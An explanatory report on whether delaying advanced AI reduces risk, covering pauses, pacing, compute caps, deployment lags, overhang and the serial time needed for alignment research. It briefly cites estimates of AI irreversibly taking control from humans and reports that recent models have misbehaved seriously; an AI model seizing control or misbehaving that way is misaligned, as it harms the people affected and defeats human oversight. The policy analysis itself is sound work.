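# Does delaying advanced AI make it safer? Research time, overhang and total risk

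## What delaying AI means and how its value is measured

Delaying advanced AI means deliberately making AI systems of a given capability arrive later than they otherwise would. Most people who favour delay do so because they expect researchers, companies and governments to use the time to make such systems less dangerous. Critics doubt that anyone would use the time well, or fear that progress after a delay will be faster and harder to manage. Much of the argument is about how much one more month or year is worth, and it rests on a few ideas about how AI develops.

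### What drives AI progress

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Software adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's answers score well on a very large set of examples and tasks. A model can score well without having the aims its developers wanted. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including when the systems are too capable for people to check easily. That last condition is the hard part, because although an engineer can test a short program that a model wrote, no team can read everything that thousands of copies of a model produce in a month.

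*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train models, run them and experiment with them. These uses compete with one another. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example breakdown for an AI company in which 64% of compute goes to research on raising capabilities, 19% to serving customers, and 4% to other research, including safety research.

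More compute is one way to get a stronger model. Another is *algorithmic progress*, which means better methods, such as more efficient training, that get more capability from the same compute. So if a government froze the number of chips in the world, that would not stop models from becoming more capable.

AI models now do part of this research. They write code and run experiments, and each better model helps build its successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes how a more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so yields a still more capable model. This loop will not necessarily keep accelerating, because extra labour does not bring extra chips, and Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow progress later. Linch (2026), in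 *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, adds that AI assistance speeds up only the research work, not the supply of chips or data, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires far more than doubling research speed.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing human experts at nearly everything. Nobody knows how long it would last. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses 1.5 years at full speed as a worked example. That period runs from when AI fully automates coding to when it beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed. Most proposals for delay aim to start takeoff later, make it last longer, or both.

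### Pause, pacing, compute cap, late start

A *pause* is a period in which work to raise AI capabilities stops. In the AI Futures Project's strictest version, companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for customers, which would leave none for training new ones. Some progress would still continue, because engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run the existing models.

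*Pacing* slows the rate of improvement without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sceptical but also distinguishes a pause, which means halting and then resuming in a worse position, from pacing, which means choosing a speed and adjusting it as conditions change. Leicht also complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve in practice, and the term is used loosely. The AI Futures Project, for example, lists a temporary pause as the simplest form of pacing.

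A *cap on compute* slows AI development indirectly, by restricting one of its inputs. Larsen and Dean propose requiring companies to disclose how they divide their compute, having an independent auditor check the figures, and then limiting the share that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the stage at which AI research becomes self-accelerating by a year. A cap is easier to audit than a speed limit, because an auditor can count chips and hours. But the regulator has to guess how much a given cut in compute slows progress, and algorithmic progress will keep changing the size of that effect.

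A *late start* postpones one step without changing the speed of the work after it. For instance, a government might forbid a certain training run before a certain date. Amodei's most recent proposal is similar but smaller in scale. After training each new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in its own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

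Policies that delay AI by the same amount can affect research differently. A six-month pause and a year of pacing at half speed might both set progress back by six months, but pacing would keep giving researchers new models to study, whereas they would get none until a pause ended.

### The value of one more month

Economists use *marginal value* for what one more unit adds to what is already there. Applied to delay, it means what one more month changes, given everything that companies and governments already plan to do. Suppose R(d) is the probability of catastrophe when the total delay is d months. The marginal value of the next month, measured in safety alone, is then

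R(d) − R(d + 1).

In a hypothetical case where the risk would be 20% with six months of delay and 19.5% with seven, the seventh month is worth a reduction in risk of half a percentage point. Any claim about the value of extra delay requires comparing the risk with and without it. An extra month can also increase the risk, in which case its value is negative.

The value of a whole policy is a different quantity, though people often confuse the two. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans, while a system of enforced risk limits lowers that chance to around 40%. The reduction of roughly 35 percentage points is the effect of the entire system, and part of it comes from safer methods and tighter monitoring rather than from extra time. The benefit of the extra time may also vary from month to month.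 A safety team might use the first month to finish tests it would otherwise have skipped, but by the twentieth it might be waiting for a model that does not yet exist.

A month's delay affects more than safety. Amodei, who argues for slowing down, also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up such cures. Anyone deciding on a delay has to weigh losses like these against any reduction in risk. The narrower dispute, over whether delay reduces risk and by how much, depends on three questions.

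The delay that matters is the *effective delay*, the number of months by which a given level of dangerous capability arrives later than it otherwise would. It can differ considerably from the wait a rule imposes. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added Amodei's 60-day wait to a model of takeoff and found that AI far beyond human ability arrived about four months later. The effective delay also depends on the capability level, since a restraint may hold back one level by half a year and another hardly at all.

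Delay improves safety only if somebody uses the added time. *Safety productivity* is how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. It varies with the kind of work and with the researchers, compute and models available. Some research is *parallelizable*, meaning it finishes sooner when more people or AI systems work on it at once, so money can partly replace time. Other research needs *serial research time*, which is calendar time that extra staff can't shorten because each step depends on the result of the one before. The more of the remaining alignment work that is serial, the harder it is to replace a month of delay with anything else.

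**How fast does progress go afterwards?** Restraining AI development may leave an *overhang*, a stock of unused inputs or abilities that allows unusually fast progress once the restraint ends or someone exploits the stock. The *catch-up share* is the fraction of the delay that this faster progress cancels, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

The answers affect one another, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that without restraint, AI would reach a worrying level A in month 12 and a far more dangerous level B in month 24. A six-month pause delays A to month 18. If nothing else changed, it would delay B to month 30, but unused chips and better methods accumulate during the pause, so B arrives in month 26.

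| | Level A | Level B | Time from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 12 | month 24 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause, no catch-up | month 18 | month 30 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause, catch-up share of two thirds | month 18 | month 26 | 8 months |

With catch-up, the pause still delays level B by two months, because it adds six months before A and removes four between A and B. People who agree on every date in the table could still disagree about whether this is an improvement. Someone who thinks alignment researchers learn most from highly capable models will count it as a loss, while someone who thinks the essential groundwork comes first and can be done on weaker models may call it a gain.

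Supporters of delay hope it will give alignment researchers more time to find and fix faults before anyone builds a system whose faults could be catastrophic. Governments and the public would also have longer to prepare.

A restraint on AI may create an overhang, a buildup of chips, algorithms and unused model abilities that makes capabilities jump when the restraint ends. Developers would then pass through the most dangerous levels faster than if nobody had intervened.

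### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 call

The idea of delaying AI reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and a government moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, while developers worked with policymakers on new regulatory bodies. The letter now carries 31,810 signatures.

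The demand for a six-month pause was narrower than many people thought. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. The leading laboratories did not stop training. When the six months ended in September 2023, the institute called for regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires* (2023).

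Pressure to slow down returned in the summer of 2026, this time from inside the industry. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that recent models had already misbehaved in serious ways. The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also supported a voluntary slowdown (*Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

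The pace of AI progress had changed considerably between the two appeals. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. From 2019 through 2025 that length doubled a little less than twice a year. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it then jumped from about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the newer model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were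 rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR also assessed Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and about 80% of the acceleration was tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimate is rough, and it falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Readers cannot check all of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

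If the central estimate is right and AI development now moves twice as fast, a six-month pause would hold back about as much progress as a year-long pause would have at the earlier speed. Slow alignment research whose steps must be done in sequence would still gain only six months.

People who want to slow down disagree about how much time they need. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In a second essay, at the end of November 2026, he rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, because America's lead over China is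 far shorter than the delay the group thinks necessary.

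## How many months a pause or speed limit really adds

A rule can delay advanced AI by much more or much less time than the rule lasts, depending on what companies can still do while it is in force.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. He said that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has also postponed one large training run by six weeks. The next day, the AI Futures Project published estimates of what each step would achieve, using its computer model of how progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research.

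Lifland gives the group's estimates for two milestones, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work and full automation of AI research. Full automation is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than only the world's best human researchers. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
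|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

The waits delay the later milestones by more than the length of the waits themselves. The six-week postponement of a training run has a far smaller effect. Lifland's median estimate is that it delays dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the postponement's length, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

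### The assumptions behind the estimates

Lifland calls the assumptions for the 60 to 90 day wait generous. They are that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by giving its researchers a series of small upgrades. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small upgrades would add up until one triggered the rule. The 14-day estimates assume that Anthropic keeps up the practice throughout takeoff, although Amodei describes it as an experiment.

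The AI Futures Project's figures are all medians from wide distributions, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The figures also depend on how fast AI would progress without restraint. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI research to become fully automated in 2027, so a rule that starts in January would have only months to take effect before the first milestone. They warn that their modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

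One changed assumption can move the baseline by more than any delay in the table. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model in which AI is slower to learn one kind of research judgement, telling whether good test results reflect real value. When that skill improves at a sixth of the speed the AI Futures Project assumes, the automation of nearly all white-collar work moves from June 2027 to February 2029. The estimated delays may be more reliable than the dates, because each delay is the difference between two runs of the same model, so an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out. An error in how much AI speeds up research would not cancel, because a waiting period works by reducing that speedup.

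### Which inputs a rule removes

Larsen and Dean point out that a policy only slows AI development if it reduces an input (training compute, experiment compute, or the labour of people and AI systems) or makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. Companies can keep using any inputs the policy doesn't affect.

A waiting period removes the newest model's labour from capability research. Engineers still work and experiments still run, and as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind. In annawang's design, a company files a fingerprint of each model version with an auditor, and for a set number of days it may use that version only for safety testing, though it may also continue training it. A stricter rule could also stop work on the next version, but annawang rejects that partly because developers would submit fewer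 versions for testing.

A 60-day wait could add four months of delay, even though so much work continues during it, because the wait recurs with each new model. A model that joins the research effort late contributes late to its successor, which then has to wait too.

This compounding matters more as AI does more of the research. In a deliberately simple version, let C(t) be the capability of the best model at time t. Human researchers add a steady amount h each month, and AI adds an amount proportional to the capability of the models in use. If those models must be at least L months old, then

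dC/dt = h + r · C(t − L),

where r measures how strongly AI labour feeds into progress. While people do nearly all the work, r is close to zero and the lag hardly matters. Once AI does nearly all of it, h is negligible and capability grows exponentially, at a rate g that satisfies g = r · e^(−gL). A two-month lag would then stretch a doubling time of 12 months to about 13.3 months, which is a slowdown of a tenth. If capability would otherwise double every two months, the same lag would stretch the doubling time to about 3.1 months, a slowdown of more than a third.

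The equation ignores chip shortages and much else in the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows the same pattern as the table, in which a given wait delays later milestones more. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because a lag slows AI most if takeoff is fast, which is when the group thinks the danger is greatest. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule without giving up much, since they would expect it to change little.

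Research can continue while a training run is postponed. Anthropic put off *pretraining*, the first stage of building a new model, from November to January. Its researchers can still use existing models to help test ideas on a smaller scale, and the run can use whatever they learn before it starts. Amodei says in a footnote that the smaller-scale work will "make up some (but far from all) of the delay" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

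If the AI Futures Project is right, that work will make up nearly all of it. The two views may be closer than they look, because Amodei is talking about a delay to Anthropic's next model, while Lifland's estimate is about dangerous capabilities that might arrive several models later.

How much delay Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause really adds depends on what the company would otherwise have done. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause could add almost no delay. We can't tell from the announcement alone.

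### Lags compared with caps on research compute

A cap on research compute restricts inputs that a waiting period does not. Larsen and Dean would count experiments, data generation, the training of stronger models and any AI labour supporting these toward the cap. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and most of the freed chips go to serving customers. They estimate that a somewhat tighter cap of 15% would cause a year's delay.

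A year may seem little for a cut of more than three quarters, but progress does not fall in step with compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

By this formula, if a company cut its research compute from 64% to 15% of the total but kept the same amount of research labour, progress would continue at about 52% of its earlier speed. AIs doing research also need chips, so if AI did all the research and its labour shrank in proportion to the compute, the speed would fall to about 23%.

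A percentage cap also loosens as companies buy more chips. The AI Futures Project's model and ronbodkin's variant both assume that compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, after about 17 months a 15% share would provide as much computing power as the 64% share did at the start. The cap would still matter, because a company without one would have far more compute by then, but the capped company would no longer be short of compute by today's standards. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limits that would not loosen this way, such as holding research compute to 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026, or to zero.

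Caps and lags also differ in when they slow research. A compute cap slows it at once, whereas a short deployment lag has little effect at first, when a slightly older model is almost as useful as the newest, and more effect later. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo, judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. They think the choice is close enough that campaigners should back whichever is clearly more feasible.

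The group has floated a lag of nine months, and Westover suggests six, both much longer than Amodei's. Westover's other option is to bar AI research from using any model made after January 2026. The permitted models would keep improving under a rolling six-month lag, but a fixed cut-off date would stop that improvement, so they would fall further behind the newest models every month.

Which rule is stronger depends on what drives progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments. In that model, halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. It gives AI labour no separate role, so a lag on research models would achieve nothing. METR's finding that AI assistance has already sped up Anthropic's research suggests that the model omits something important.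 Tadepalli takes a middle position, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Allowing for that lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half, and Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours limits on research compute.

Cheating would shorten the actual delay under either rule. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a lag needs audited accounts of compute just as a cap does, because a company could run a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean think that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error in a company's accounts to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to deceive them.

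### How Anthropic's steps look to Amodei and to a critic

Anthropic says it postponed pretraining to improve its models' alignment and to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No incident prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

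Rojas reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. These transfers take people away from capability research, an effect separate from the 2 to 3 days that Lifland attributes to the pretraining delay.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He is judging the delay by how much ground Anthropic would lose in the race, and six weeks is half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

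The company that slows down can lose a lot even when the effective delay is small. Suppose Anthropic were about to reach some dangerous capability a month before anyone else, and then lost six weeks. A rival would get there first, and the capability would arrive only a month later than it would have otherwise. A law that bound every American company would stop American rivals from overtaking in this way, but Chinese developers could still catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. Domestic rules could therefore add a delay of about a year at most. All the delays in the table fall within that limit.

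In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before the catastrophe he expects, when it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, and he finds this offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

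His calculation deliberately favors Anthropic by assuming that all progress stops during each wait and that no overhang builds up. Gould and Bostock, whose model lets research continue with older AI systems, get 37 days to superintelligence, less than half his figure.

But Häggström would still object if the delay were longer. He would welcome three extra months if the only alternative were full speed, but Anthropic could also stop. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Amodei compares the waits and postponements with the few months that separate Anthropic from its rivals, while Häggström compares them with abandoning the project. Lifland, whose group thinks safety will take many years of slowdown, still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in it as practice for longer ones.

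## Alignment research that more researchers cannot speed up

The value of a delay depends on the serial research time of the remaining alignment work, meaning how long that work would take with unlimited staff and money. An extra three months could be decisive for a nearly finished project and almost useless for one that needs another twenty years.

An exact definition starts by dividing the work into tasks. Each task has a minimum duration that extra people can't shorten, and some tasks cannot begin until others end. Add up the minimum durations along every chain of dependent tasks, and the longest total, S, is the serial research time of the whole project. If the project also needs W person-years of work and N equally able people share it, it will take at least

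max(S, W/N)

years. Hiring helps as long as W/N is the larger number. Once W/N falls below S, further hiring achieves nothing.

### Why some steps resist hurrying

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research non-profit, argued that safely aiming a powerful AI at a chosen goal probably requires concepts that nobody has yet. He compared the task to Einstein's development of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry. In his view, such advances need somebody to withdraw for years and rebuild the basic concepts, and nobody can work out a theory's consequences before it exists.

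Experiments can also take time that adding researchers doesn't shorten. A researcher who wants to know whether a trait instilled early in training survives to the end has to wait until training finishes. Money helps, since more chips can shorten the run up to a point, and a hundred unrelated experiments can run at once. The waits add up only when researchers need each result to decide what to try next.

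Training people takes years, and Soares thinks a field often has to raise a new generation within a half-right framework before someone young enough sees what is wrong with it. He thinks alignment may need several rounds of this. A reader who agreed with him estimated that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, and that alignment was then 10 to 15 years old.

Researchers can also spend years on a wrong approach before they recognise the mistake. *Interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a model, offers a possible example. For years much of the field believed that neural networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons (the small units that make up a network), an idea called superposition. That would make studying the neurons directly hopeless, so many teams trained a second network, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the concepts. Cammarata argues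 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleague Chris Olah misread the founding example in 2019. A car detector in an image-recognition network had seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now thinks this was ordinary generalization.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the argument as a working hypothesis. It is disputed, as the headline of an article in The Information shows (*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives it some independent support. That work, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

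If Cammarata is right, more people could have shortened the detour. He never saw another circuit like the car example and knows of none in print. A few independent teams looking for another in 2020 might have exposed the error early. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss at Google DeepMind, where the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team judged these tools mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's internal numbers, and now thinks it would have learned much faster by trying them on practical tasks. It had predicted that on one such task the tools would produce detectors that coped better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly failed to. Better checking would have saved some of the time that looks serial in hindsight.

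### Soares's toy model

Soares illustrates serial time with invented numbers. Suppose aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of these split into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, because only a tenth of them would do the job correctly, and only half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chunks that each take at least 25 years, however many people work on them.

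The four chunks can run side by side, so S is 25 years. If every researcher is competent, the whole project takes this long:

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away. Four people who start on the chunks today will finish in 25 years, a year before AGI arrives. Suppose also that a piece of research would complete all 900 person-years of divisible work at once but bring AGI forward by two years. AGI would then arrive in year 24, a year before the chunks are finished. Because the toy model assumes that AGI is safe only if all the research is done, AGI would be unsafe. The trade would also gain nothing, since 36 people could have done the divisible work within the same 25 years.

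Soares aimed this argument at researchers who justified work on AI capabilities by saying that it advanced alignment more than it advanced capabilities. He thought they were using up scarce calendar time to finish work that was never going to hold up alignment.

A tenth of the work in the model is serial, but the earliest finish date depends on the length of the longest chain, not on that fraction. If the same 100 person-years formed twenty chains of five years each, a large enough team could complete everything in five years. A field might have very little serial work and still need decades if most of that work lay in one chain.

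Soares's clearest example of parallelizable research is what he calls "AI psychologizing". With good enough tools for seeing inside an AI, many researchers could study the same system and piece together how it thinks, although he doubts that anyone will get that far in practice. He puts theoretical work on minds and how they pursue goals at the other extreme. Much current research falls in between, and as a rule of thumb, he considers it easier to divide the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave.

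### What a year is worth if nobody knows S

With Soares's numbers, the value of time is all or nothing. The year that lets the last chunk finish is worth everything, and any other year is worth nothing. Real researchers don't know how long the longest chain is, and their uncertainty smooths this out. Let T be the number of months until AGI without any delay. If safety requires the chain to be finished, and the rest of the work will be done in time, then the value of one more month after d months of delay is

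R(d) − R(d + 1) = P(T + d < S ≤ T + d + 1),

with S also in months. In words, a month is worth the probability that the last serial step finishes during that month.

For example, someone who thinks S is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50 years should value each month of delay in that range at a sixth of a percentage point, or two points a year. Someone unsure even of the order of magnitude might spread the odds evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 10 years is as likely as 10 to 100 years. For that person, a year of delay is worth about six points if AGI is three years away and about one point if it is twenty years away. Neither guess about S is based on data, and if AGI is three years away, the second makes a year of delay worth about three times as much as the first does.

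Soares doesn't derive his numbers from data either. He says his real view of the research landscape is more complicated, and that 25 years seems fast to him for the kind of conceptual progress he has in mind. His evidence is the history of mathematics and physics. One reader objected that theoretical work is almost uniquely serial and that engineering is far easier to divide, citing rapid technical progress in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, many engineers could work on it in parallel.

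That answer is reasonable if alignment needs a comprehensive theory. Another reader suggested that a practical craft might be enough to keep the next generation of models safe, and that those models could help improve the craft before anyone built stronger ones. On that view, the research is a chain of many short steps, and safety depends on finishing each step before the next model arrives. The dispute is hard to settle by measurement because nobody can list or time the steps to a solution before knowing what the solution is.

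### Does capability research have serial steps too?

The bargain in the toy model gives up two years only if the work really brings AGI forward by two years. Whether it does depends on what limits capability research, to which the same formula applies. If AGI requires a long chain of dependent discoveries, work outside that chain does not bring it closer. A reader raised this with Soares and guessed he would answer that building unaligned AGI probably needs few further serial steps, if any. In that case labour and chips limit progress, and almost any contribution brings AGI forward a little.

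A single project may bring advanced AI forward by very little. Soares notes that mainstream results have less effect on the date because somebody else would often have found them a few months or years later. He considers unusual research less likely to affect timelines but able to shorten them a lot when it does, and he wants both kinds of researcher to be careful about publishing. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, most single projects probably shift the date by less than that.

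Under the even spread from 0 to 50 years, losing three days lowers the chance of success by less than 0.02 percentage points. Even a modest alignment result could outweigh that loss. Soares's warning is stronger when a whole community of researchers excuses its capability work in the same way, because the lost days add up.

### Researchers who do not "stack"

Soares has a separate argument for expecting alignment to need a lot of calendar time. He says that researchers *stack* if, for example, quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. He thinks alignment researchers don't, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

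1. The space of possible approaches is enormous, and most people can make progress in it only by following an intuition of their own.
2. People with a promising intuition are rare, and two of them seldom share the same one.
3. Each new research leader therefore sets off in a new direction instead of speeding up the existing ones.
4. Assistants and operational support can make one leader perhaps twice as fast, but not many times faster.
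5. So recruiting more leaders does little to shorten the time to a solution.

For the third step he cites five well-known alignment researchers: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. He thinks none of their research programmes does much to speed up the others. He also says he tried several ways to get research leaders to work in one direction and failed, though he allows that someone else might succeed.

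Five people and a few failed attempts are weak evidence, and the failures have another explanation. A critic pointed out that good alignment researchers are not necessarily good at managing teams, and that even good managers should expect to fail many times before they succeed.

The same critic doubted that poor stacking has anything to do with alignment. Nobody believes that a million people could build a nuclear power plant a thousand times faster than a thousand people could. Soares's own comparisons support the critic, because they suggest that leaders are hard to duplicate in general. He mentions Napoleon, who could not find other generals with his gift, and Steve Jobs, who in Soares's view never found a worthy successor.

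Adding researchers does not speed up capability research proportionally either. By Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling the labour without adding compute makes software progress only slightly more than twice as fast. These diminishing returns favour delay only if they are worse in alignment than in capability research. This is plausible while alignment lacks an agreed framework and capability researchers have clear targets, but Soares's argument does not establish it.

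The last step is the weakest. Soares supports it with another toy model, in which every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years. Adding leaders then changes nothing, because the first to start is the first to finish. He concedes that real paths differ in length, so newcomers should save at least some time, but they could save a lot. If each path independently takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, one leader needs 30 years on average. The fastest of four leaders working separately finishes after 18 years on average, and the fastest of nine after 14. The gain comes from not having to guess in advance which path is short. It runs out near the ten-year minimum, which remains serial however many people join.

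### The case for many separate agendas

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, accepts much of Soares's description but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In his May 2023 memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, he argued that AGI might arrive before the existing teams could finish, so the field should pursue more research agendas in parallel. He wanted agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", meaning that whatever makes one fail should not make the others fail.

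Some arithmetic shows how much that condition matters. Suppose each of twenty agendas has a 5% chance of succeeding in the time available. If the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all twenty share a fatal mistake, and that without the mistake each would have an independent 10% chance. Each agenda still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 44%, and adding more such agendas could never raise it above 50%. If Cammarata is right that the evidence was misread, the field's long reliance on superposition is this sort of shared mistake.

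Kidd also preferred many small organisations to a few large ones, because an organisation that outgrows its research managers loses its focus. In his account, the field is short of *research leads*, people who can form their own view of how AI could go wrong and change direction as the technology changes. Engineers are much easier to find, since short courses can train many of them. His evidence is mostly anecdotal. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, shrank partly because it could not hire or train enough research managers. After a long hiring freeze, Soares's institute took on five people as soon as it found a suitable lead.

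To produce more leads, Kidd recommended mentorship within a group of peers. Mentors pass on knowledge that nobody has written down and help newcomers avoid predictable mistakes. But mentorship takes time, so it cannot help much if AGI is only a year or two away. It might also make research agendas more alike, because people tend to inherit their mentors' assumptions. Kidd's advice was "download, but don't defer", and he reported that MATS participants had usefully criticised their mentors' research.

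Adding research agendas can make delay more valuable. When success is unlikely, each added agenda is one more that might finish during an extra year. Extra time starts to matter less only when there are so many agendas that one would probably succeed without it.

### Interpretability with 18 months to pay off

Researchers' expectations about how much time is left also affect which projects they start. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in its priorities (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking each network into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the past year it had turned to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science on how models think and generalize.

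This was much less ambitious than the earlier goal. Amodei had written that being able to look inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), and he had hoped that interpretability would mature before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

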